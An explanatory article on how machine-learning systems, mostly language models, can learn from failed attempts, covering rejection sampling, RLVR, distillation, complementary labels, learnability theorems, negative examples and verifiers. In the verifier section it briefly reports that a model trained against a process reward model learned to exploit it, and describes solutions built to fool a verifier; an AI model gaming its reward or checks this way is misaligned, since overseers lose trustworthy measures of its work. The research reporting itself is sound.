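# Learning from Failure in Machine Learning: Wrong Answers, Bad Teachers and Error-Driven Curricula

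## What counts as a failure in machine learning, and what usually happens to it?

In machine learning, learning from failure means making use of a system's wrong answers and unsuccessful attempts, which most training pipelines throw away. Language models, programs that generate text, produce very large numbers of these failures because developers often have a model attempt the same math or coding problem many times and keep only the attempts that pass a check. Some alternatives train a model on the failed attempts, while others use the failures only to pick the next exercise. The idea is older than language models, but most recent work concerns them, so the definitions here use a language model throughout.

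### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the model usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.

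Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy case, the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. Lowering the loss raises p, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount.

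Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to an existing model, using a chosen set of example texts such as worked solutions. The loss raises the probability of whatever text the developer supplies, whether it is right or wrong, so the developer has to decide beforehand which texts are worth copying.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. In the simplest version the student fine-tunes on text that the teacher wrote. A fuller version compares the two models' probabilities at every token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

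KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the student gives little probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. A teacher with the probabilities in the toy case would pass on that "the" is a reasonable second choice after "all", which a single example sentence cannot show.

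It also matters who writes the text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on refining models after their initial training, Lambert (2025) contrasts the older practice, where the teacher writes, with on-policy distillation, where the student writes and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The student then gets guidance where its own text has gone wrong, including on mistakes that may never appear in the teacher's text. On-policy methods also usually reverse the divergence, to KL(p ‖ q).

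In reinforcement learning there is no text to copy. The model makes attempts and each attempt earns a reward. Where a program can check the answer, the reward can be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the method is then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy gradient is the rule that turns rewards into changes to the model:

update ∝ average over attempts of [A × ∇ log π(attempt)]

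π(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the whole attempt, and ∇ log π(attempt) is the change in the parameters that would raise it fastest. A is the advantage, meaning how much better the attempt did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. In the simplest versions every token in an attempt gets the same A, whichever token was responsible for the outcome.

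### A problem with eight attempts

Suppose a model gets the following problem. A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then raises the reduced price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? The answer is $75, because the cut brings the price down to $60 and the increase adds $15.

The model makes eight attempts. Three reach the correct answer, 75. Three end at 80 because they treat the two changes as cancelling out. One works out the cut correctly but stops there, at 60, and one applies only the increase and gets 100. With three correct answers out of eight, the success rate is 0.375.

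A common baseline in RLVR is the average reward of the group. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The advantages of the three right attempts and five wrong ones sum to zero. Raising the probability of the right attempts is called positive sample reinforcement, and lowering that of the wrong ones is called negative sample reinforcement. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

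### Kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a wrong answer, meaning one that fails the check. A model is more likely to give some wrong answers than others. In the example, 80 is a near miss, a plausible error that the model gives substantial probability, since it turned up as often as the right answer. The answer 100 turned up once.

A suboptimal attempt falls short of the best achievable result without being simply wrong. For example, one of the three right solutions might reach 75 only after two pages of unnecessary steps. Some failed attempts are also worse than others, especially for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as searches or commands. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) describes a system that ranks an agent's failed attempts at a task, treats the least bad one as possible evidence of partial progress, and draws lessons by comparing it with the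 worst.

The model never solves some tasks. If all eight attempts at the coat problem had failed, the group average and every advantage would be zero. The policy gradient would also be zero, because there would be no better answer to compare the wrong ones to. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model repeatedly on a large problem set. The model solved about 40% of the problems almost every time and failed about 18% almost every time. The rest, roughly two in five, had mixed outcomes like the coat problem.

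What counts as a failure depends on the verifier, the program or model that judges an attempt, and a verifier can be wrong in both directions. *Terminal-World* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, re-examined 300 attempts that the automatic checker had marked as failed. Four other language models read the instructions and the full record of each attempt, and by majority vote they judged that about 68% had completed the task. Those judges may have been too generous, since they only read the records. Even so, a good share of the "failures" in such data were probably rejected because the test was too strict or badly written. It is just as easy to accept a bad attempt. A checker that looks only at the final number will pass an attempt that reaches 75 by a lucky guess.

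### The usual treatment

The default is rejection sampling, in which the developer generates many attempts, keeps those that pass the check, and fine-tunes the model on them. For the coat problem, the developer adds three solutions to the training set and deletes the other five. Lambert describes a broader variant for tasks without a checkable answer, in which a separate model scores the attempts, usually ten to thirty or more per prompt, and the developer keeps the best.

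*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this filter repeatedly. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer once for each problem in a set, always taking the most probable token. The method fine-tunes the original model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then has the improved model try the same problems again, repeating until progress stops. *STaR* also shows how this relates to the policy gradient. If the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline to subtract, a wrong attempt contributes zero to the gradient.

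The filter has two advantages. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its data, so leaving errors in risks teaching them, and checking a final answer needs no human labour. The filter also assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which does not. This is likely to hold on average but will fail in particular cases.

STaR also reports that discarding failed attempts stalls the loop, because a problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set. The method therefore gives the model the correct answer as a hint, prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. STaR uses failures to decide which problems get a second try, but it never trains on the failed text.

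For the coat problem, deletion loses several things:

- The attempt that stopped at 60 contained a correct first step.
- The three attempts that ended at 80 share one misconception. Deng and colleagues found both this pattern, frequent errors that converge on the same answer, and its opposite, rare errors that scatter, and they read the former as a sign of systematic misunderstanding.
- The success rate of 3 in 8 disappears as well, unless the developer records it separately.

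Keeping only correct attempts also skews the training set towards problems the model can already solve. If the developer keeps every correct attempt, a problem solved in all eight attempts contributes eight texts, the coat problem contributes three, and an unsolved problem contributes none. Keeping one solution per problem reduces this skew but still leaves out the unsolved problems. Even Deng and colleagues, whose method is designed to make use of errors, leave out any problem on which all sixteen attempts failed.

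### Two jobs for a failure

Developers can train on a failed attempt by including it in the loss in some form, or they can use the failure to decide what to train on. In the second case, they may delete the text and keep only the fact that the model failed, how often it failed, or what it failed at.

The crudest way to use the five wrong coat solutions is to fine-tune on them unchanged. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) justifies this by arguing that wrong attempts often contain valid intermediate reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) relies on a similar idea, that a long wrong solution still demonstrates the behaviour of reasoning. For agents, *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) attributes the value of a failed attempt to how the agent observes, acts and verifies.

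Other methods train the model to avoid the failure. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, pair a right answer with a wrong one and train the model to favour the right one. They assume the model learns most from plausible errors, because obvious ones are already easy to avoid. If so, it would learn more from the three solutions ending at 80 than from the one ending at 100.

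Copying a failed attempt assumes that most of its steps are sound, while suppressing it assumes that most are not. If most are sound, penalising the whole attempt does damage, as *Terminal-World* points out. For example, penalising the attempt that stopped at 60 would also make the correct step from 80 to 60 less likely. Credit assignment tries to avoid this by working out which steps caused the outcome. *TRACE* (2026) gives each turn of an agent's attempt its own score. In one failed web search, the six turns score +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0, −4.83 and −0.78, so the attempt was on course until the fifth.

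A failed attempt can also be repaired. *MedEvo* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, keeps the part before the error, has the same model rewrite the rest, and trains on the repaired version. Failures can also be used to train a different model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, criticises STaR for discarding the information in wrong outputs and describes a successor, V-STaR, that improves a verifier alongside the model that writes the solutions.

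The other job needs much less from the failed text. A success rate of 0.375 may be reason enough to practise the coat problem more, or before something harder. The three answers of 80 suggest a shortage of exercises on successive percentages. *CurateEvo* (2026) automates this kind of diagnosis by having a language model read failed attempts, name the weakness each one exposes, and propose changes to how the training data are selected or rewritten.

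Two loosely used terms cover some of these methods. "Negative distillation" can mean training a student to move away from a negative teacher, which is a deliberately flawed model, or distilling from a good teacher's wrong outputs. Both use failures as training material. "Error-based curriculum" refers to rules that use failures to show where to train, choosing or weighting examples by how the model currently fails on them. It is related to boosting, an older technique that gives extra weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. Neither term covers repairing a failed attempt or relabelling it as a success at some other goal, so the table sorts the methods by what they do with a failure.

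| Family | Job | What it does with the failure | Why the failure should be informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling (the default) | None | Deletes it | It assumes that only correct attempts are worth copying |
| Imitation | Material | Fine-tunes on it as ordinary text | Many of its steps and habits are sound |
| Avoidance | Material | Lowers its probability, alone or against a right answer | A near miss shows where right and wrong part ways |
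| Negative teacher | Material | Moves the student away from a flawed model | The flawed model favours the tokens that lead astray |
| RLVR with a baseline | Material | Lowers the probability of attempts that did worse than their group | Attempts at the same problem are directly comparable |
| Correction | Material | Joins it to a repair, a hint or an error message | The difference between the two shows what to change |
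| Verifier training | Material | Gives it to a judging model as an example of a wrong answer | A judge has to see errors to recognise them |
| Relabelling | Material | Counts it as a success at what it did achieve | An attempt that misses one goal shows how to reach another |
| Reweighting | Where to train | Gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong | A mistake marks something not yet learned |
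| Difficulty selection | Where to train | Uses the success rate to choose the next problem | Problems that the model sometimes solves are within reach |
| Diagnosis | Where to train | Infers a missing skill and gathers data for it | A recurring error points to a gap in the training data |

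## How much can a wrong answer tell a learner?

Information theory can measure, in bits, what a learner gains from finding out that an answer is wrong. An outcome that the learner expected with probability q provides −log2 q bits, so less expected outcomes provide more information. If the learner gave an answer probability p, it gave probability 1 − p to that answer being wrong, so finding out that it is wrong provides −log2(1 − p) bits.

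### The arithmetic of ruling out an answer

Suppose a learner gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, gives one wrong answer 0.5, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over other wrong answers. Ruling out the wrong answer at 0.5 provides −log2(0.5) = 1 bit. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.5 makes them sum to 1 again, which raises the right answer from 0.3 to 0.6. Ruling out a wrong answer with a probability of 0.01 instead provides only about 0.015 bits and raises the right answer to 0.303.

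Being told the right answer, which had a probability of 0.3, would give the learner −log2(0.3), or about 1.74 bits. The learner can gain the same amount by ruling out wrong answers. After the first bit, the remaining wrong answers hold 0.4 of the probability, and ruling them all out adds −log2(0.6), or about 0.74 bits. The number of eliminations needed depends on how much probability each wrong answer held.

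In the coat problem, the model answered 80 in three of eight attempts. If we treat that share as the answer's probability, ruling out 80 provides 0.68 bits of information and raises the probability of the right answer from 0.375 to 0.6. Ruling out 100, which appeared once, provides 0.19 bits and raises it to 0.43. Ruling out a wrong answer provides more information when the model is very confident in it, such as 3.3 bits at a probability of 0.9.

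The formula applies to answers, but a language model writes whole texts. A solution of several hundred tokens almost never recurs word for word, so its exact text has a probability close to zero, and ruling it out gives the learner almost no information. The learner gains the 0.68 bits only if it treats the failure as evidence against the answer 80, or against the idea that the two price changes cancel out. The formula also assumes that the probability removed from the wrong answer spreads over the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities. This may not hold for a neural network, because one change to its parameters affects many answers at once.

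### Labels that name a wrong class

The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers. A complementary label names a class that an image does not belong to, such as "not a 4" for a handwritten 7. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training on such labels because they are easier to collect. Picking the right class from a long list is slow, but a worker can quickly say whether an image belongs to one class chosen at random. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one.

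With K equally likely classes, an ordinary label provides log2 K bits and a complementary label provides log2(K / (K − 1)). For two classes, both provide 1 bit, because "not class 1" means "class 2". For three classes, the figures are 1.58 and 0.58 bits. For ten classes, they are 3.32 and 0.15 bits, so an ordinary label provides about 22 times as much information as a complementary one.

Ishida and colleagues assumed that the excluded class is a random pick from the K − 1 wrong ones. Their complementary loss is large when the classifier gives a high score to the excluded class. They proved that, for certain loss functions,

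R = (K − 1) × C − M1 + M2

where R is the ordinary loss on the true labels, C is the average complementary loss, and M1 and M2 are constants. The condition is that the basic loss ℓ satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1 for any score z. A developer can then estimate and minimise the ordinary loss without seeing a single true label. The classifier's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, which is the usual rate for ordinary labels too. However, the guarantee contains a factor of K(K − 1) or larger, so it weakens quickly as classes are added.

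In one experiment, a simple linear classifier trained on 500 images of each handwritten digit was about 95% accurate with three digits and between 56% and 59% accurate with all ten. Ten digits are harder to tell apart than three whatever the labels, so the weaker labels explain only part of the drop.

Random exclusion poorly describes how errors arise in practice. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) pointed out that people choose which class to exclude according to the image and their own experience, and adapted the loss to use estimates of those tendencies. A language model's errors are even less random. A math problem has so many possible answers that a randomly chosen wrong one would give a learner almost no information. The model's own failures are more informative because the model concentrates its probability on a few of them.

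### Near misses

The idea that some wrong examples teach more than others goes back at least to Winston's (1970) MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built of toy blocks. A teacher showed it an arch and then a near miss, such as the same blocks with the two uprights touching. Since the scenes differed in one respect, the program could conclude that an arch needs a gap between its uprights. A pile of unrelated blocks would have differed from the arch in too many ways for the program to identify which difference mattered.

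Winston's near miss is close to the correct example, while in work on language models a near miss is usually an error to which the model gives substantial probability. An error can fit one definition and not the other. In the coat problem, the attempt that stopped at 60 is one step short of a correct solution, but only one attempt in eight made that mistake. The answer 80 is three times as common, and it comes from a misunderstanding that makes the solution wrong from the start. An error close to a correct solution helps with credit assignment because it narrows down which step went wrong, while the error's probability determines how many bits the learner gains.

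### Learning a language from valid sentences alone

Some things are impossible to learn without negative examples, however many positive ones there are. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for a simplified model of language learning. In his model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages. It receives one string at a time, guesses the language after each, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct one. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, a learner can succeed on any countable list of candidates if every string comes with a label saying whether it belongs to the language. Some simple lists are impossible to learn from valid strings alone.

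For example, suppose whole numbers stand in for sentences, and the candidate languages are the set of all whole numbers and every finite set of them. The learner sees 1, then 2, then 3. If it settles on "all whole numbers" when the true language is only the numbers seen so far, no later valid example will contradict it. If it never settles on "all whole numbers", it fails when that is the true language. Labels solve this problem because, when the true language is finite, the learner eventually sees a number labelled as outside it.

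Dana Angluin later worked out exactly when valid strings alone are enough to learn a language. Each candidate language must contain a finite set of strings that is not contained in any smaller candidate within that language. The language of all whole numbers has no such set, because every finite set of numbers is itself a candidate.

Gold started from a claim in psycholinguistics that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this claim contentious now. Johnson (2004) describes how some cognitive scientists built on it to argue that, if children get no negative evidence, an innate ability must keep them from settling on too broad a language. Johnson also notes that views differ on what Gold's theorem shows.

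Language models only have to produce valid sentences, which is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner that sees only valid strings can reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. Their algorithm keeps a series of candidate languages, each contained in the one before, and generates from the narrowest. However, a learner that keeps moving to narrower languages may never produce much of the true one.

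Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists of languages, no generator can learn to avoid every invalid string and still be able to produce every valid string it has not seen, a property they call breadth. If one could, a learner could check which strings lie within its range and so identify the language, which contradicts the results of Gold and Angluin. The proof assumes that the range can be checked, which is true of any system that writes one token at a time. For generators that eventually stop changing, the result holds even if they may miss a finite number of valid strings. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also found a trade-off between validity and breadth.

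Kalavasis and colleagues showed that negative examples remove the trade-off between validity and breadth for every countable list of languages, provided the generator learns from both valid and invalid strings. They take this as theoretical support for the feedback that developers give models after initial training. The support is indirect because the theorem concerns a learner that receives unlimited labelled examples, whereas a language model gets a finite number of corrections, mostly on its own outputs. The theorem establishes that valid examples alone are not enough, but not how much a few thousand invalid ones would help.

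Li and colleagues studied a learner that sees pairs of strings, one valid and one invalid, without being told which is which. If the data contain no errors, this is worse than seeing valid strings alone. When two candidate languages share no strings, one valid string identifies the right language, but pairs that each contain one string from each language are consistent with both. If the data contain errors, however, the pairs can be more useful. For example, if each candidate language contains every string except one, every correct pair must include the string missing from the true language, so the learner can detect a corrupted pair by that string's absence. A learner that sees only valid strings has no such check, and a single bad example can prevent it from identifying the language.

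### The likelihood-ratio experiment

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of a limited number of wrong answers on language models. They used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. They trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. The positive adapter was trained on questions paired with their right answers, and the negative adapter was trained in exactly the same way on questions paired with a randomly chosen wrong option. For "Which substance is a compound?", the positive adapter's training answer was "table salt", while the negative adapter's might be "salt water".

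At test time the system gives each option the score

score = log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question)

where p₊ is the probability from the positive adapter and p₋ the probability from the negative one, and then picks the option with the highest score. An option scores well if it looks like a right answer and does not look like a wrong one. If each adapter modelled its own kind of answer perfectly and both kinds were equally common, the ratio of the two probabilities would equal the odds that the answer is right.

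The untrained model chose correctly 60% of the time on 1,172 test questions. Training on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and adding the negative adapter raised it to 81%. Hamdan and Yuret repeated the comparison with two more models and with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
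|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 took eight more training updates and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret concluded that so few wrong answers could not have taught the model much science. They think the model already had the knowledge but also gave high probability to other plausible answers. Their measurements fit this. The positive adapter made right answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The negative adapter made wrong answers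 more likely and right answers less likely, although it was trained on no right answers. Replacing the positive adapter with the untrained model made little difference.

They then varied the kind of wrong answer. Wrong options for the same question helped most, followed by wrong answers to other ARC questions. Completely unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" as an answer to the question about compounds, helped least, but accuracy still reached about 70%, compared with 66% from right answers alone.

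The ranking matches the information argument, but the gain from unrelated text does not. The model already gave "is playing the piano" almost no probability, so ruling it out should have helped very little. The subtraction itself probably accounts for some of the gain. Some phrases are probable whatever the question is, and a second model trained on mismatched answers gives them high probability too, so subtracting its score cancels their general advantage.

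The gain may also be smaller on wrong answers from other sources, because the wrong options in the test came from the same source as those in training. The negative adapter may have learned partly what an examiner's wrong option looks like. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings. Hamdan and Yuret note that their system cannot easily write text, because it has two sets of probabilities to combine, so they tested it only on choosing among given options. All the tests were in English. They suggest using the system to judge answers or detect false statements.

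### Making wrong answers more plausible

If learners gain the most from plausible errors, it might help to generate them deliberately. Di and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. A solution received the highest reward if its final answer was wrong, its format was correct and its reasoning looked good to two judges, one of them a reward model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A correct answer received little reward, and broken formatting received a penalty because the model could otherwise have produced "wrong" answers by leaving the answer out. The model's errors were mostly misapplied theorems and false facts inside otherwise coherent reasoning, while ordinary failed attempts contained more obvious breaks in logic.

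Di and colleagues took three models already trained with reinforcement learning and trained each to prefer its own right solutions over these manufactured wrong ones. The models' average scores on seven tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 39.43 to 39.89, from 32.14 to 32.69 and from 24.53 to 24.77. These gains of a quarter to half a point are much smaller than the 2.03% that the paper's abstract reports. The largest gain on a mathematics test, from 11.0 to 14.7 on the 2024 AIME competition, amounts to about one more problem out of thirty. Pairing right solutions with ordinary failed attempts, pairing them with wrong solutions written under a simpler reward, and fine-tuning directly on wrong reasoning each left all three models with lower scores than they had after reinforcement learning alone.

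Plausible wrong options also matter when a model practises on multiple-choice questions. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) cut ten-option questions down to the right answer and one wrong option, or distractor. They measured a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong answers that chose it. After training, they tested the models on the ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% when trained with the weakest distractor, 46.7% with a random one and 47.0% with the strongest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2% respectively. Training with the weakest distractor clearly lowered accuracy, but choosing the strongest over a random one gained less than a point.

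A question whose only wrong option is absurd harms training because the model can earn its reward by elimination, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning it happened to write. Guo and colleagues found that models trained with weak distractors soon answered many questions correctly every time and wrote shorter responses. A right answer that the model would have picked with probability 0.95 provides only 0.07 bits of information.

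One method for improving questions runs for seven rounds. In each round it generates a new distractor (a wrong answer option), tests how often it fools the model, and keeps it if it does so more often than the weakest existing one. On medical questions, training on the improved questions raised Qwen2-7B's average score to 42.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's to 51.9%. Training on the original questions gave 40.9% and 49.5%, so the method added about 1.7 and 2.5 points. The headline gain of about 3.2 points is relative to models that had no such training.

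Distractors suited to one model were not always best for another. When a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, estimated their strength, the chosen distractors did slightly worse than random ones. A distractor can also be too plausible. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator proposed at least one option that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues added a check for these because the model would otherwise lose reward for a correct answer.

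### Training a judge on right and wrong attempts

In the experiments on choosing among options, the system acted as a verifier. Failures are well suited to training verifiers because a wrong attempt gives a verifier more information than it gives a model that writes solutions. For a model that writes solutions, a wrong answer rules out only one of very many possibilities. A verifier only decides whether a solution is right, so it has two classes, and a complementary label identifies the correct class just as an ordinary label does. If half the attempts in the training set are wrong, each failure provides one full bit, the same as each success.

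Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for language models. They fine-tuned a model to solve grade-school math problems and sampled 100 solutions for each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. They trained the first model only briefly, because with longer training its solutions became too similar to give the verifier a useful range of errors.

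V-STaR (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) adds a verifier to the STaR loop. The model that writes solutions still trains only on those that pass the check, but the verifier trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, collected over all rounds. On math and coding tests with LLaMA2 models, V-STaR improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods of self-improvement and verification.

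In these systems the label covers the whole solution, so the verifier has to infer where a failed solution went wrong. Process reward models are verifiers that score each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, up to the first mistake, and collected about 800,000 labels. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-level verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems. A verifier trained on final answers managed 72.4%, but it had different training data, so the step labels may not explain the whole gap. The labellers were mainly sent near misses, solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because solutions with obvious errors were less useful.

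Human labels are expensive, and Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from a model's further attempts. The model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. In the coat problem, the step from $80 to $60 would get a high label even in the attempt that stopped there, because most continuations from it would reach $75.

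Since 2025, trained verifiers have become less common on tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) that it had tried process reward models but dropped them and used fixed rules to check answers. Steps were hard to define, automatic labels were unreliable, and a model trained against a process reward model learned to exploit it.

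Trained verifiers remain useful where no simple check exists, as with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and grade it, added a check that the faults were real, and used the grades to train the model that writes the proofs. With many attempts per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for university students.

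A small verifier can still beat a larger general model at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Di and colleagues used a reward model with 4 billion parameters. Given one right and one wrong solution to a competition-style math problem, it picked the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025. Before training on right and wrong solutions, the small model scored 48.5%, no better than chance.

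The wrong solutions in that test were ordinary errors, and the small verifier was much less reliable on errors written to deceive it. Di and colleagues had trained a model to write plausible wrong solutions, partly using this verifier's scores. Most of the model's wrong solutions received positive scores, in a range close to that of right solutions. In one example, the wrong solution scored 3.34 and the right one 3.21.

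## Can wrong solutions be used as ordinary training text?

Fine-tuning on unedited failed attempts makes sense only if wrong solutions help the model more than they harm it, which depends on how much of each solution is correct.

In one example from Tian and colleagues' training data, a graph shows how far a driver had gone at each hour, and the question asks for the average speed over five hours. The labels on the vertical axis rise by 40 miles every two grid lines, but the solution counts every line as 40 miles. It therefore gets 320 miles instead of 160, and 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The solution correctly treats the graph as cumulative, checks the total by adding up the hourly distances, and divides correctly, so apart from the misread axis, the text a student model would copy is careful work.

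### Students trained only on wrong solutions

Tian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, write solutions to mathematics problems, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then fine-tuned students of 3 to 32 billion parameters on equal numbers of right solutions, wrong solutions, or both. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 53.5% whether it had trained on right or wrong solutions. The surprise came on other subjects. MMLU-Pro is a test of multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in subjects from law to biology. Accuracy in percent after training on mathematics was:

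| Student | Untrained | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 | 25.6 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 47.2 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8 | 54.3 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 36.9 |

Tian and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. First, right solutions follow a few templates that a student can learn as shortcuts, while wrong solutions fail in so many ways that it has to learn whatever is useful across all of them. Second, the training loss falls more slowly on wrong solutions, which they take as a sign of less overfitting. Third, students trained on wrong solutions explore more. When reasoning about subjects other than mathematics, one such student had an average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, of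 0.92, against 0.67 for the student trained on right solutions. It also wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often.

Their method, Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW), trains on right and wrong solutions together and gives more weight to examples on which the student has stopped improving. If an example's loss fell by Δ between one pass through the data and the next, its weight is

w = α (1 − σ(βΔ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. The formula never uses the right or wrong label, but early in training 75–80% of the most heavily weighted examples were wrong solutions.

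With Qwen2.5-7B, GLOW averaged 67.3% on general subjects and 55.2% on mathematics, compared with 65.6% and 52.7% for ordinary training on the same mixture. Training on right solutions alone gave 51.4% on general subjects, so most of the improvement over that score came from including the wrong ones. With the 32-billion-parameter student, GLOW and training on wrong solutions alone both scored 81.2% on general subjects.

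### Were the wrong solutions really wrong?

Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the wrong solutions by type of error. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System". According to the prompt in the paper's appendix, this category covers cases where the reference answer was incorrect or the checker misread a correct answer. If Gemini's labels are roughly accurate, most of the "wrong" mathematics solutions were right. This also weakens the argument from diversity, since most of the solutions fall into one category, which is not a kind of reasoning error.

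Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with solutions to MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test. Only 23% of these wrong solutions fell under "Evaluation System", and nearly half contained logical errors. This time, training on right solutions gave better results in the subject the students were trained on. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 53.2% on MMLU-Pro after training on right solutions and 45.8% after training on wrong ones. On mathematics, now the unfamiliar subject, wrong solutions beat right ones by about two points on average across the five students, but had no advantage for the two largest. The large gains from wrong solutions came in the original experiment, where most of the solutions marked wrong were probably correct.

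Answer formatting may explain some of the rest. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The grader was evidently failing to find an answer in most of its output. Fine-tuning on complete solutions teaches a model to finish with an answer the grader can read, which raises the score without any better reasoning. A student fine-tuned only on correct solutions to mathematics problems may also be worse at ending with an option letter.

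Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on wrong mathematics solutions, and 53.2% after training on more than twice as many correct solutions to MMLU questions. The model is very unlikely to have learned more law and biology from wrong mathematics than from correct answers in those subjects. More likely, it already had the knowledge, and both kinds of training helped it to reason at length and state an answer.

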